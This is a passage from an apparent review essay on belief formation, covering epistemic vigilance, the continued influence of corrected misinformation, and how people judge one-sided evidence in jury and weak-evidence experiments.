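Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and colleagues take a much more favourable view, that humans have evolved a capacity for *epistemic vigilance*, which means screening what others say for error and deceit. As Porot and Mandelbaum summarise the argument, people gain enormously from communication but also risk being misled, because speakers can be ignorant, careless or dishonest, so communication could not have evolved unless listeners could assess speakers and check claims against what they already know. Mercier adds that the evidence for mass gullibility is weak even where one would expect to find it, as with propaganda, advertising and rumours.

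The spelling studies fit the part of vigilance theory about checking claims against existing knowledge. They don't test how well people assess speakers, which matters more when the subject is unfamiliar. The theory is also compatible with people trusting by default, which can be sensible when most speakers are honest.

Porot and Mandelbaum agree that people are often shrewd, but attribute this to a separate rejection process that works on claims people have already accepted. It checks whether a claim is plausible, whether its source is reliable and whether it fits the person's other beliefs. Its capacity is limited, and people can't use it under cognitive load. They are most likely to use it when they expect someone to challenge their beliefs, as a religious person might at dinner with two famous atheists. This would explain why someone who readily believes a stray remark can also be stubborn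 in an argument.

They support it with their own evolutionary story. Perception is mostly accurate, so early minds could safely accept what they perceived. Most of what people told one another was probably true as well. Detecting falsehoods became important only later, and humans then acquired a second process for it. But Sperber and Mercier can tell an equally plausible story in which listeners needed defences from the start, so evolutionary arguments won't settle the question.

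This two-part theory explains why people reject some claims and fall for others, but it has difficulty explaining the results of the spelling task. The students rejected false sentences even though they had another task to do. They weren't expecting an attack on their beliefs, and the sentences were about soap, not religion. Porot and Mandelbaum tentatively suggest in a footnote that there may be more than one rejection process. If one of these is fast and effortless when people have relevant knowledge, their theory can explain the students' results. It would then differ from the view of Richter and colleagues mainly in holding that people briefly accept a claim before rejecting it.

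### What could tell the two sides apart

One useful experiment would combine the spelling task with a demanding memory task. If rejection needs attention, a heavy enough memory load should stop readers from rejecting false sentences, and the extra delay in answering "yes" should disappear, whereas it should remain if checking is automatic. The result would be evidence about whether rejection takes effort, but it wouldn't show whether acceptance comes first.

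For that, researchers need to look at the first moments of understanding. *Non-strategic detection of identity-threatening information* contrasts a serial model, in which people detect a problem only after taking in a message, with a parallel model, in which they detect it while taking the message in. A Spinozan should expect an early moment when a false sentence makes it easier to answer "yes", just as a true one does, before rejection reverses the effect. The parallel model gives no reason to expect this. If researchers don't find such a moment, a Spinozan can always say that it was too short to measure, so the test is fair only if the Spinozan says in advance how long acceptance should last.

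Unfamiliar claims avoid the timing problem, because readers have no knowledge with which to reject them. Richter and colleagues used such claims in the spelling task only as fillers. Researchers could make them the main material, with no labels, and compare them with obvious truths and obvious falsehoods. If understanding is believing, a sentence such as "Toothpaste contains sulfur" should favour "yes" over "no" as much as an obvious truth does. Hasson and colleagues used a similar logic in a word-recognition test, and found that unlabelled statements had an effect closer to that of false statements than to that of true ones. If the effect of unfamiliar claims in the spelling task also fell between those of truths and falsehoods, a Spinozan would have to explain why readers who had accepted a claim, and had no grounds for rejecting it, didn't respond as they do to obvious truths.

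## Experiments on information that is later withdrawn or corrected

In the experiments with labelled sentences, participants learned that a claim was false at about the moment they read it. Most corrections in ordinary life come later. A newspaper might report the cause of a fire and correct it two days later, after readers have had good reason to believe the report and time to draw conclusions from it. Experiments on retractions follow this order, so they test how well people can undo a belief they already hold. They can't test whether understanding a claim includes accepting it, because participants are supposed to accept the claim at first.

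In an early example, the suicide-note study that Mandelbaum relies on, people kept rating their ability in line with a made-up score even after they understood and accepted that the experimenters had chosen it at random beforehand. Psychologists call this effect belief perseverance. *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports the study's two experiments, with 60 female high-school students and 144 female undergraduates.

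A random score is equally probable whether or not a person is perceptive, so it should not influence her self-assessment once she knows it was random. Ross and colleagues suggested that people explain their results to themselves in a biased way. For example, a student who believes she got 24 out of 25 right might remember all the friends who confide in her. Those memories are still true after the debriefing, but she searched for them because of the score. If she treats them as a fair sample of her experience, she is neglecting selection. In line with this explanation, Ross and colleagues found that a "process" debriefing, which also told participants about perseverance itself, generally removed the false self-assessments.

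### The warehouse fire

Most later experiments use news stories. Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, gave 61 students at the University of Michigan 13 short reports about a warehouse fire. One group read that a short circuit had occurred near a closet containing oil paint and gas cylinders. Six reports later, they read that the closet had contained neither. A second group read about the paint and gas but never saw the correction. A third read that the closet was empty and that a shop across the street sold paint and gas.

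The students wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on something else, and then answered ten questions whose answers they had to infer from the reports, such as what could have caused the explosions. The researchers counted the answers that fitted a fire caused by carelessly stored materials. Students averaged 3.88 such answers without the correction, 3.40 with it, and 1.13 in the group that read about the shop. Measured against that last group, the correction removed only about a sixth of the influence of the paint and gas, and the reduction was not statistically significant. The influence that remains after a correction is called the continued influence effect.

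Forgetting the correction can't be the whole explanation, since 80% of the students who had read it could recall it. Having paint and gas in mind isn't a sufficient explanation either, because most of the third group remembered what the shop sold but rarely used it to explain the fire.

When asked directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13% of all the students named the paint and gas. Many were therefore using the materials in their inferences without being prepared to blame them for the fire. They accepted the claim in the sense that they treated it as true when making inferences, and researchers who asked only about the cause of the fire would have missed most of this acceptance.

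In a second experiment with 81 students, some of those who read the correction also learned that investigators had found petrol-soaked rags in suspicious circumstances. The table gives the average number of answers of each kind. The last column counts direct mentions of the paint and gas across both memory tests.

| What the group read | Paint-and-gas inferences | Arson inferences | Direct mentions |
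|---|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then "the closet was empty" | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| Paint and gas, then "the closet was empty" and signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Signs of arson only | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

The correction alone again had almost no effect. Students who were given another explanation made nearly as few paint-and-gas inferences as those who had never heard of the materials, although they still mentioned the materials often. The bottom row also shows that the inference count is imprecise, because it includes any answer that blames carelessness, which people may give without having read about paint in a closet.

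Readers can keep drawing conclusions from false information after it has been corrected. Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, found that students who read a correction immediately made as many inferences from the false information as students who read the correction later in the story. If corrections failed only because readers didn't revise conclusions they had already drawn, the early correction should have worked better. False information that a story only implies may be even harder to correct. Rich and Zaragoza (2016), in *The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports*, found that it resisted correction more than explicitly stated false information did.

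Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were*, repeated the 1994 experiment online in French. Their 44 participants answered six inference questions by dividing ten points among four answers, one of which fitted the false information. Participants who had read about the paint and gas and then the correction gave those answers 21.7 points in total on average, and people who had read from the start that the closet was empty gave them 15.8. Spreading the points evenly would give 15. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations, less than half the 1.52 found in the original experiment. With so few participants, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.3.

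An earlier replication by Connor Desai and Reimers (2019) found no difference. Laurent and colleagues report that its comparison group received a message saying that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas had been empty. This group referred to the materials as often as people who had first read that the materials were there. The correction may have worked completely, or denying a claim may suggest it to people who have never heard it. The subtitle of *The Implications of Corrections* (Bush, Johnson and Seifert, 1994), "Then Why Did You Mention It?", is the question a listener would likely ask.

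### How much a correction achieves

Corrections appear more effective in the wider literature than in the warehouse experiments of 1993, where they seemed almost useless. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. They found an average correlation of only 0.05 between reading false information that was later corrected and people's final judgements, equivalent to about a tenth of a standard deviation. Chan and colleagues (2017) analysed 52 samples with 6,878 people and found a much larger effect remaining after correction, between 0.75 and 1.06 standard deviations. But they also found that corrections reduced belief by between 1.14 and 1.33 standard deviations.

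Both meta-analyses find that false information keeps some influence on average after a correction, but their estimates of how much are too far apart for either to be a safe guide to a particular case. Corrections also clearly change minds. Laurent and colleagues cite a third meta-analysis, by Walter and Murphy (2018), in which corrections reduced belief by a moderate amount. "Continued influence" therefore usually means that a correction only partly removes the effect of the false information.

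Judges withdraw information in a similar way when they tell jurors to ignore inadmissible evidence. Steblay and colleagues (2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants and found that such evidence still affected mock jurors' verdicts after this instruction. Jurors seemed to comply better when the judge gave a reason for the ruling. These results are weaker evidence that people can't set information aside because jurors may be unwilling rather than unable to do so, as with the defendant's admission to his lawyer.

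### Failing to remember and failing to revise

Psychologists have two main explanations for the continued influence effect, and both could be right. According to the retrieval account, people store both the false information and the retraction in memory. A question about the fire brings the paint and gas to mind automatically because they are familiar, but remembering the retraction takes effort and sometimes fails. People may therefore recall a correction when asked about it but not think of it while explaining an explosion.

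The other explanation is incomplete updating. Readers build a *situation model*, a mental picture of what happened and why. Removing the paint and gas from that picture would leave the fire without a cause, so readers remove them only partly or not at all. On this account, signs of arson helped so much in the second warehouse experiment because they gave readers another cause for the fire.

An experiment on reaction times suggests that false information can also compete with its replacement. Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Suppression of Misinformation in Memory*, had 133 students read stories such as one about an athlete who is going to play for Boston and then turns out to have signed for Dallas. After a sentence about "his new team", a word appeared and students had to say whether it had been in the story. When the word appeared after 300 milliseconds, they were slower to recognise "Dallas"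 if they had first read that the athlete would play for Boston than if they had seen Boston mentioned only in passing. When it appeared after 850 milliseconds, there was no such delay. The delay was reliable across students but not across stories, so a few of the stories may have produced it.

Until recently, nobody had measured readers' situation models in these experiments. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) measured them in 435 people in the UK in *The continued influence effect and situation models*. Participants read that a waterworks had shut down because of dead fish in the river. One reporter blamed a pharmaceutical company for dumping toxic waste. Another later said there was no evidence of this and that the company's factory complied with all standards. Each reporter was either a journalist who had shared truthful information in the past or a blogger who had shared something wrong or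 misleading.

Half of the participants read about each reporter's background just before his statement. The rest read about it only after they had read the statement and answered nine questions about what they thought was happening, such as how risky the water was to drink. The answers measured the situation model, once after the accusation and once after the retraction. Everyone then spent 45 minutes on other tasks, including reading *The Great Gatsby*, before rating statements such as one that said the company should take responsibility.

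People who knew the reporters' backgrounds in advance agreed more with the accusation when a journalist had made it, and less when a journalist had retracted it. These effects were about equal in size (0.35 and −0.32, on a scale where 1 would be a perfect relationship). Among people who learned the backgrounds afterwards, neither effect was detectable (0.03 and −0.05). This group treated the accusation much as others treated one from someone they knew to be a credible journalist. They trusted a stranger by default and did not revise that trust when they found out who he was.

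Hey and colleagues conclude that credibility matters only if it can shape the situation model as people build it. The retrieval account predicts some effect in the late group, because this group had also known the backgrounds for most of an hour before the final test. But they may have forgotten the backgrounds or mixed up the reporters. The credibility check at the end doesn't rule this out, because it showed participants the descriptions again.

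The statistical analysis supports the updating account less clearly than the comparison between groups does. For people who knew the backgrounds in advance, the situation models accounted for the effect of the accuser's credibility, but for only about a quarter of the effect of the retractor's credibility (0.08 out of 0.32). Hey and colleagues suggest that people also remembered the retractor's credibility separately, but they can't explain why the same didn't happen with the accuser.

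Two other results surprised Hey and colleagues. In the early group, what people thought before the retraction predicted their final judgements about as well as what they thought after it, as if they had kept the old picture alongside the new one. In the late group, people's first picture hardly predicted their second. They can only speculate that knowing the sources gives readers a more systematic way to revise. More generally, the researchers measured the situation models but did not manipulate them, so a participant who distrusts drug companies could have blamed the company in both sets of answers without the first causing the second.

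### Impressions of people, and corrections that backfire

Retracted claims about a person's character seem easier to discard than retracted claims about the cause of an event. Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Did he or didn't he?*, asked people to form an impression of a man called John from 27 statements about his behaviour. Most were neutral, but one might be that he had an affair with his best friend's wife, or that he kicked his dog in the head. Some participants later read that he had not done it. In one of three experiments, the retracted claim still made John less likeable or affected what people inferred about him. In the other two, people discounted it completely.

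Other studies are just as mixed. Mickelberg and colleagues cite one in which people fully revised their view of a student after the claim that he had slapped his girlfriend was retracted. In another, people still held a retracted diagnosis of schizophrenia or depression against a patient. In a third, by Thorson, a corrected allegation about donations from a felon hurt a politician only among supporters of the other party. A retracted claim may influence people for longer when it fits what they already believe, as the diagnosis and the politician's donations did. But in each of their experiments, Mickelberg and colleagues had included a statement that fitted the claim (for example, that John and his wife saw a marriage therapist), and the claim did not reliably continue to influence people after it was retracted.

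Some researchers have worried that corrections do harm, because repeating a false claim to deny it makes the claim more familiar. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, tested this with obscure claims that people first encountered in a fact-check, where harm seemed most likely. In three experiments with 1,718 people, some participants saw claims marked "TRUE" or "FALSE" and answered questions about them a week later. Others answered the questions without having seen the claims. The main measure was how far people's answers to indirect questions agreed with the false claims, on a scale from 0 to 10.

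In the first experiment the corrections backfired slightly, as people who had seen them scored 5.40 and people who had not scored 5.06. But when people rated the false claims directly, the two groups gave the same ratings. In the second experiment, which had more people, those who had seen the corrections scored 4.99 and those who had not scored 5.01. In the third, people had to remember a pattern of dots while reading each fact-check. Those with an easy pattern scored 4.74, significantly lower than the 5.11 of people who had seen nothing. Those with a difficult pattern scored 5.08, so the corrections did not backfire even when readers were distracted.

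The third experiment also bears on the dispute about distraction. The difficult pattern weakened the effect of "FALSE" labels on the indirect questions but not the effect of "TRUE" labels, as the Spinozan account predicts. When people rated the claims directly, however, the difficulty of the pattern made no significant difference for either label. The retrieval account can also explain the asymmetry on the indirect questions. A familiar claim seems true, so people who have forgotten its label will tend to believe it, which is a mistake only if the label was "FALSE".

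### What helps, and how long corrections last

The best-supported way to reduce people's reliance on withdrawn information is to give them an alternative explanation, but it must account for the same event. A list of the stationery in a warehouse, unlike signs of arson, could not explain a fire there. Often no alternative is available, because investigators may know that the first explanation was wrong before they know the right one.

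Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010), in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*, found that warning people in detail about the continued influence effect beforehand also reduced it but did not eliminate it.

Repeating the false claim seems to be safe, so a correction can remind readers of what they read before. Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, describe earlier experiments in which such reminders made corrections more effective, presumably because readers notice the conflict when they see both versions together. They then recorded the eye movements of 74 students reading news stories in which the second article sometimes corrected the first. Readers put more effort into the passages that contained corrections, and read faster overall when the correction included a reminder. More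 proficient readers also benefited more from corrections. The results suggest that reminders make it easier to fit the correction into the story, although people could also have read faster because they skimmed material they had seen before.

Much of this effect fades with time. In their second experiment, Ecker and colleagues tested some people immediately and others after a week. The table shows the average scores of people who saw each claim together with its label.

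| Claims and measure | Never saw the claims | Saw them, tested at once | Saw them, tested after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, indirect questions | 5.01 | 3.65 | 4.99 |
| False, direct rating | 4.29 | 2.37 | 3.99 |
| True, indirect questions | 4.77 | 6.87 | 5.48 |
| True, direct rating | 3.77 | 5.56 | 5.71 |

After a week, the "FALSE" labels had lost all their effect on the indirect questions and most of their effect on direct ratings, while the "TRUE" labels kept about a third of their effect on the indirect questions and all of it on direct ratings. Corrections still helped. Among people who first saw a false claim without a label, those who then saw the correction rated the claim 3.82 a week later, compared with 5.06 for those who did not.

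Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, cite a study by Swire-Thompson and colleagues that followed people for a month. Belief in the corrected statements moved back towards its original level, mainly among people who did not remember the correction, but never rose above it. This supports the retrieval account of why corrections fade, even if incomplete updating explains why they do not fully work on the first day.

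### When it is reasonable to go on believing

Connor Desai, Pilditch and Madsen (2020) argue in *The rational continued influence of misinformation* that a retraction often should not return people to what they believed before they heard the claim, though the experiments above assume it should. A retraction is only another piece of testimony, so if the person retracting may be unreliable, some belief in the original claim can be warranted.

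The updating rule shows how this could produce the warehouse result. Suppose a reader starts at odds of 3 to 7 that the closet held paint and gas, and any report about the closet is four times as probable if it is true as if it is false. After reading that the materials were there, the reader should be at 12 to 7, or 0.63. An equally reliable report that the closet was empty brings the odds back to 3 to 7, or 0.30. The comparison group in the 1994 and 2023 experiments read only that the closet was empty, so its members should be at 3 to 28, or about 0.10. Perfectly rational readers would therefore show a continued influence effect. If the retraction had a likelihood ratio of only 2 in favour of an empty closet, readers who had seen both reports should fall only to 0.46.

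Connor Desai and colleagues tested these assumptions with 101 people. On average, participants' views about the reliability of the two sources made it rational for the withdrawn information to keep influencing them, though very few individuals revised their beliefs as the full model requires. A rational reader would also rely less on the withdrawn information when given an alternative explanation. Petrol-soaked rags are evidence of arson, and if arson explains the fire, there is no need to assume that paint played a part.

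This argument explains the first warehouse experiments much less convincingly. The correction there reduced the inferences by a sixth at most, although nearly all the students remembered it. Readers who trusted both reports equally should have returned to their starting point. They could have stayed so close to 0.63 only if they thought the second report was almost worthless, and nothing in the story gave them a reason to think so.

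It also applies only to retractions that contradict the original claim and leave its source some credibility. A retraction can instead reveal that the original evidence was worthless, as when we learn that the man who calls himself Fritz is a pathological liar. Likewise, in Ross and colleagues' debriefing, the experimenters who had supplied the scores said that they had made them up, so participants no longer had two conflicting sources to weigh. Participants also knew that the sentences in Dimitri's police report came from unrelated cases. Someone who has just learned that an experimenter lied might doubt the debriefing too, but someone that suspicious should also have doubted the process debriefing, which generally worked.

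The waterworks experiment also varied when people read the descriptions of the sources, which provides another test that doesn't depend on how much anyone trusts a retraction. The early and late groups read the same statements and the same descriptions of the reporters, but in a different order. A rational judge who remembered them would give the journalist more weight than the blogger in either order. The late group gave them equal weight, so unless its members had forgotten who the reporters were, they failed to use information that should have changed their minds.

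## Jury experiments in which one side's arguments are missing

Someone who reads a correction learns which beliefs to revise, but people who hear only one side of a lawsuit get no such help. Everything they heard may be true, and they need an argument they have never seen. Clients who watch their lawyers rehearse a case in a mock trial are often dismayed by how strong the other side's case looks, even when they already knew its general outline. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) tested whether people with no stake in a case also underestimate the side they haven't heard.

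### An arrest in a drug store

In one case, union representative David Thornton visited a Thrifty Drug store to talk to employees, as he had often done. This time the manager told him he could talk to them in a back room during their breaks, leave, or be arrested. The union contract allowed the store to restrict him to the back room and break times, but the store had never done so before. Thornton said he would rather be arrested. The police handcuffed him in the store and held him briefly in a cell, but he never faced trial. He sued the company for false arrest.

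Thornton's side argues that the company never meant to prosecute him and used the arrest to intimidate a union man. The company's side argues that the contract gave the manager the right to set the rule, and that a recent policy change is irrelevant.

Brenner and colleagues gave six such cases to 137 students at San Jose State University. Two were civil, two criminal and two about child custody. About a quarter of the students acted as jurors, who read the background and both sides' arguments and then voted individually. The others read only the background for two cases, the background and the plaintiff's arguments for two more, and the background and the defendant's arguments for the last two. ("Plaintiff" here includes the prosecution in criminal cases and the mother in custody cases.) For each case, they predicted how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff and gave a range they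 were 90% sure contained the true number. The jurors made the same predictions about 20 other jurors.

The students who read only one side had good reason to allow for the other. Brenner and colleagues told them repeatedly, in writing and aloud, that the jurors had read both sides. They also explained that each student's side was chosen by chance, so getting Thornton's argument was no sign that he had the better case. The arguments contained no surprising deductions and, according to Brenner and colleagues, no facts beyond those in the background. The drug-store case is a slight exception, because the company's reason for the new rule (the conversations took up too much time) appears only in its own argument. But anyone who had read the background could guess that the company would rely on the contract.

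The table shows the average number of votes for the plaintiff that each group predicted, in this experiment and in a later one with video.

| Experiment | Plaintiff's side only | Both sides | Defendant's side only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written arguments, six cases | 12.3 | 11.3 | 9.5 |
| Video, two cases | 12.6 | 9.9 | 7.7 |

In all six written cases, students who read only the plaintiff's side predicted more votes for the plaintiff than students who read only the defendant's side, with an overall gap of 2.8 votes. For the video version, 203 students watched actors deliver each side's case in a speech of about four minutes, and the gap between the one-sided groups rose to 4.9 votes. Some of that increase comes from the choice of cases, because the video version used only the two civil cases, which had an average gap of 3.6 votes in writing.

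### Whether the gap is a mistake

Someone who reads an unexpectedly good argument for Thornton has reason to predict more votes for him. Over many cases, though, good and bad surprises should cancel out, so the average prediction should stay at 10.3 votes, the average from the background alone. The plaintiff's arguments alone raised it by 2.0 votes, and the defendant's alone lowered it by 0.8. With only six cases, both sides' arguments may have happened to be better than anyone should have expected. Brenner and colleagues made this less likely by keeping the arguments predictable.

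The students who read both sides are an imperfect standard, because they overestimated the plaintiff's support among the actual jurors by 1.8 votes. Students who read only the plaintiff's side overestimated it by 2.6 votes, while those who read only the defendant's side underestimated it by just 0.2. The defendant's-side group therefore looks biased when compared with students who read both sides, even though its predictions were almost exactly right. The gap between the two one-sided groups is better evidence of bias, because students were randomly assigned a side and all predicted the same votes, so the two groups' differing averages couldn't both be right.

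People who read only one side were not always less accurate on individual cases. Those who read only the plaintiff's side missed the true number of votes by 4.4 on average, but those who read only the defendant's side missed it by 3.6, the same as those who read both. In the video version, people who saw one side did slightly worse than those who saw both, but chance could easily explain the difference.

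The gap also varied between cases, from 0.5 votes to 5.9. Brenner and colleagues report that it was largest when the two sides' arguments were about equally persuasive, with a correlation of −0.75 between the gap and the difference in persuasiveness. With only six cases, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 to reach the usual cutoff for significance, so this result is only suggestive. The pattern makes sense, though, because readers can often tell from the background when one side has a much better case.

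### Confidence in half the story

Students who saw only one side's arguments gave slightly narrower ranges than students who saw both. They should have given wider ones, because predicting the jurors' votes is harder without seeing everything the jurors saw. Their ranges averaged 10.4 votes against 11.1 in the written version, and 7.9 against 8.6 in the video version. Both differences were statistically significant but small. In another experiment, Stanford students who read both sides of the written cases gave ranges averaging 8.8 votes, so the difference between the two universities was about three times the effect of reading one side.

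Brenner and colleagues think people's confidence depends mainly on how well the information fits together. In their view, one side's argument makes a consistent story, and adding the other side's argument makes it less consistent. They cite two earlier findings that fit this explanation. Peterson and Pitz asked people to predict how many games baseball teams would win, and people generally gave wider ranges when the information conflicted (good pitching but poor hitting, for example). Oskamp gave people increasing amounts of generally consistent information, and they became more confident but not more accurate.

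### Asking about the other side first

The last experiment tested a simple remedy. Each of 149 Stanford students read the plaintiff's side of one civil case and the defendant's side of the other. Before making a prediction, half of them rated whether they expected the missing arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read.

The rating reduced the average gap between the two sides' readers from 7.1 votes to 2.7. In the first case, students who skipped the rating predicted 15.7 votes for the plaintiff after reading the plaintiff's side and 5.9 after reading the defendant's. Students who made the rating predicted 13.9 and 10.1.

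On a five-point scale where 3 meant equally strong, students gave the missing side an average of 2.8. This suggests they didn't have a low opinion of the arguments they hadn't read, and if they had, asking for that opinion would not have removed more than half of the gap. It seems that most students made their predictions without thinking about the missing side, and would have expected it to be nearly as strong if they had. Most also understood the value of seeing both sides, since 60% of those asked said it would make them more confident.

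The question may instead have hinted at what the experimenters wanted, or students who ticked "equal" may have picked a number nearer to 10 just to be consistent. Either would shrink the gap without making anyone think about the company's contract. Brenner and colleagues also don't report whether the rating made predictions more accurate. Their statistics for this experiment imply that they analysed about 85 students, not 149, and they don't explain the difference. The remedy takes little enough effort to be worth trying, but there appears to be no published direct replication of it or of the other jury experiments. All the participants were students, and they didn't deliberate together as a real jury would.

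### Readers who don't know that a side is missing

Outside the laboratory, people often don't know that they have heard only one side of a dispute. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, studied this situation with 1,261 Americans recruited online. Participants read about an invented school whose local water supply was drying up, and recommended either merging it with another school or keeping the two separate. A control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. The other participants read the neutral point and only one side's arguments, half of them those for merging and half those for staying separate.

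Of the people who read all the arguments (the control group), 55% recommended merging. The share was 33 percentage points higher among people who read only the arguments for merging, and 32 points lower among people who read only those against. Yet people who read only one side considered their information just as adequate, and felt just as competent to decide, as the control group did. They were also more confident that their recommendation was the best one, averaging 71 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 65 in the control group.

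Some of the one-sided readers then saw the arguments they had missed. Their average confidence fell from 71 to 67, and 52% of them now recommended merging, compared with 55% of the control group. Gehlbach and colleagues had predicted that people would stick with their first opinion. About two-thirds did keep their original recommendation, but enough changed their minds to make the overall result similar to the control group's. However, the participants had no earlier opinions about this school, and people may be much harder to persuade on an issue like capital punishment.

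The finding about confidence agrees with the narrow ranges in the jury experiments, although the two groups knew different things. Nobody had told the readers of the school article that anything was missing. If they assumed it was a fair summary, they were right to be more confident when every argument pointed the same way. A judge who neglects selection can likewise reason correctly from a false belief about how a lawyer chose the facts.

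Gehlbach and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may find their result too obvious to be interesting. Their measure of adequacy is a more serious problem. Its five questions asked whether the information was relevant, believable, important and trustworthy as well as whether there was enough of it, and half an article can be as relevant and believable as a whole one. The researchers also asked how far people still had questions about important details. The average answers were near the middle of the scale in every group, so people didn't think they knew everything, but those who had less information didn't feel less informed.

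The published experiment repeats an earlier one by the same researchers, with similar results. Klein and O'Brien (2018) reported a related finding, that people use less information than they think to make up their minds. An outside team, Holzmeister and colleagues, replicated it in 2024, in a project where 14 of 26 replications succeeded. But the finding concerns how much evidence people use before deciding, so we can learn little from it about how they treat evidence that someone has left out.

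People can sometimes notice that an article is one-sided. Perfors, Navarro and Shafto (2018), in *Stronger evidence isn't always better*, gave 571 people a short article in which a journalist quoted two or three people about a political candidate or climate change. Sometimes everyone quoted agreed, and sometimes one person dissented. Readers then said whether they thought the journalist was impartial, biased, or biased but trying to look impartial. The most common answer was "biased" when nobody dissented and "impartial" when somebody did. The question drew readers' attention to bias, though, and they may not look for selective quoting unless prompted.

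People who choose evidence for others seem to expect this suspicion. In a companion experiment, 566 people played the journalist and picked up to three interviews to include. Most included the lone dissenter, and they did so as often with 15 interviews to choose from as with five. With 10 or 15 interviews, leaving the dissenter out would have represented the average opinion better. Perfors and colleagues suggest that people may include a dissenter to avoid seeming biased.

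### When a weak argument lowers belief

Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman found in 2011 that a weak argument for a claim can make people believe it less. In one of their questions, some participants read that hybrid and electric cars could reduce carbon emissions, and estimated how likely it was that these cars would make up at least a fifth of the American fleet by 2025. Others also read that the Senate had passed a bill with a $250 tax credit for buying a hybrid. These participants thought the outcome less likely, although people who judged the tax credit separately said it counted in favour. Simply failing to allow for missing arguments would not explain this result, because any argument for a claim should then make people believe it more.

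In NHPR's *Is Weak Evidence Better Than No Evidence?* (2013), the psychologist Tania Lombrozo describes an experiment on election predictions. In October 2010, participants rated the chance that Republicans would win the House of Representatives. The average was 64.8 out of 100 among people given no further information, and 56.3 among people who had read that a Colorado newspaper had endorsed one Republican in a close race. When participants could choose between $10 for certain and $30 if the Republicans won, those who knew about the endorsement were also less likely to choose the bet.

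Fernbach and colleagues think that people concentrate on the cause they have been given and forget the others. Someone who has read nothing about hybrids may think of petrol prices or better batteries, while someone who has read about the $250 tax credit thinks about that instead.

Jurors may also be reasoning sensibly. When an advocate offers a weak argument, listeners may infer that the advocate has nothing better. Lombrozo compares this to a letter of reference that praises only the candidate's taste in ties. Harris, Corner and Hahn found that faint praise lowers people's opinion of a candidate, and they argue that this is rational if the writer knows the candidate well and would be expected to mention anything more relevant. Likewise, a prosecutor who calls only one witness, with circumstantial evidence, may persuade a juror that the defendant is innocent.

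Four experiments in *When negative evidence increases confidence* (McKenzie, Lee and Chen, 2002) support this explanation. People heard both sides of a dispute, and a weak second case often made them more confident that the first side was right, especially when the first case was strong. McKenzie and colleagues argue that people expect each side to present a biased summary of the evidence, so they require a case to be fairly strong before they count it in that side's favour. When a weak case was clearly unbiased, it moved people towards the side it supported.

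Fernbach and colleagues report in their abstract, reproduced in the online discussion *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, that the second of their five experiments ruled out the explanation that people infer no stronger evidence exists. They also found the effect with everyday questions where nobody is arguing a case, such as whether milk would spoil after half an hour without power to the fridge. Commenters in the discussion still defend the inference, because people who make a claim usually give their best evidence for it. One adds that a $250 credit suggests only token support in Congress, which would be a good reason to lower the estimate. That objection applies to the question about cars but not to the one about milk.

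### The Stick Contest

In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) tested the explanation about advocates with a game in which everyone knows how strong the evidence could be. Five hidden sticks are each between 1 and 9 inches long. One contestant wins if the judge decides that the sticks average more than 5 inches, and the other wins if the judge decides that they average less. Both contestants can see all the sticks, but each may show the judge only one.

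The 723 participants first imagined themselves as the contestants and said which stick each would show first from a set of 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches. Then they played the judge, saw a single stick from one contestant, and marked their belief on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 was neutral. A 6-inch stick from the contestant who wanted "longer" is weak evidence for that side, and a 4-inch stick from the other contestant is weak evidence for the opposite side.

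About two-thirds of participants expected contestants to lead with their strongest stick. For them, a weak stick lowered belief in the contestant's claim, to an average of 34.7. Among the rest, who expected a weaker stick, the average was 50.1, so the weak stick hardly changed their belief.

Barnett and colleagues explain this with a model of a judge who considers which stick a contestant would show from each possible set. The judge expects a contestant to show a particular stick with a probability proportional to L^β. L is how strongly a naive judge would believe the contestant's claim after seeing that stick, and β is how hard the judge thinks the contestant is trying to persuade. If β is 0, the judge expects a random stick, and as β rises, the judge increasingly expects the most persuasive one. The best fit to the data was a β of 2.26, which makes a stick that would leave a naive judge's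 belief at 0.8 nearly five times as likely to be shown as one that would leave it at 0.4.

Even the suspicious judges may have been too trusting. Suppose each stick is equally likely to be any whole number of inches from 1 to 9. If the 6-inch stick is the longest of the five, the average of all five can be over 5 inches only if the other four average at least 5, with none over 6. The chance of that is about 3%, compared with about 54% if the contestant had picked the stick at random. An answer of 34.7 is in the right direction but still far above 3. Some of the gap is reasonable, because a judge can't be sure that contestants always show their best stick, and people tend to avoid the ends of a scale. But the result is consistent with people allowing too little for what an advocate leaves out, even when a weak argument lowers their belief.

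The experiment measured people's expectations but didn't change them, so inattention alone might have affected how some participants answered both parts. Barnett and colleagues used attention checks to reduce this risk. Their model also fitted the data only slightly better than a rival model in which evidence must exceed a fixed threshold, whoever supplies it. The link between people's expectations and their judgements is better evidence for their model, because the threshold model doesn't predict it. Everyone also played the contestants before playing the judge, so they had already thought about how contestants choose their evidence. That may have helped them in the same way that rating the other side's strength helped the Stanford students.

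### When to expect each effect

Both of these seemingly contradictory effects can come from overlooking arguments that nobody has mentioned. Students in the jury experiments failed to think of arguments against the side they had read, while in Fernbach and colleagues' account, people fail to think of reasons in favour beyond the one they have read. This neglect can raise or lower belief, depending on what the listener would otherwise have thought of.

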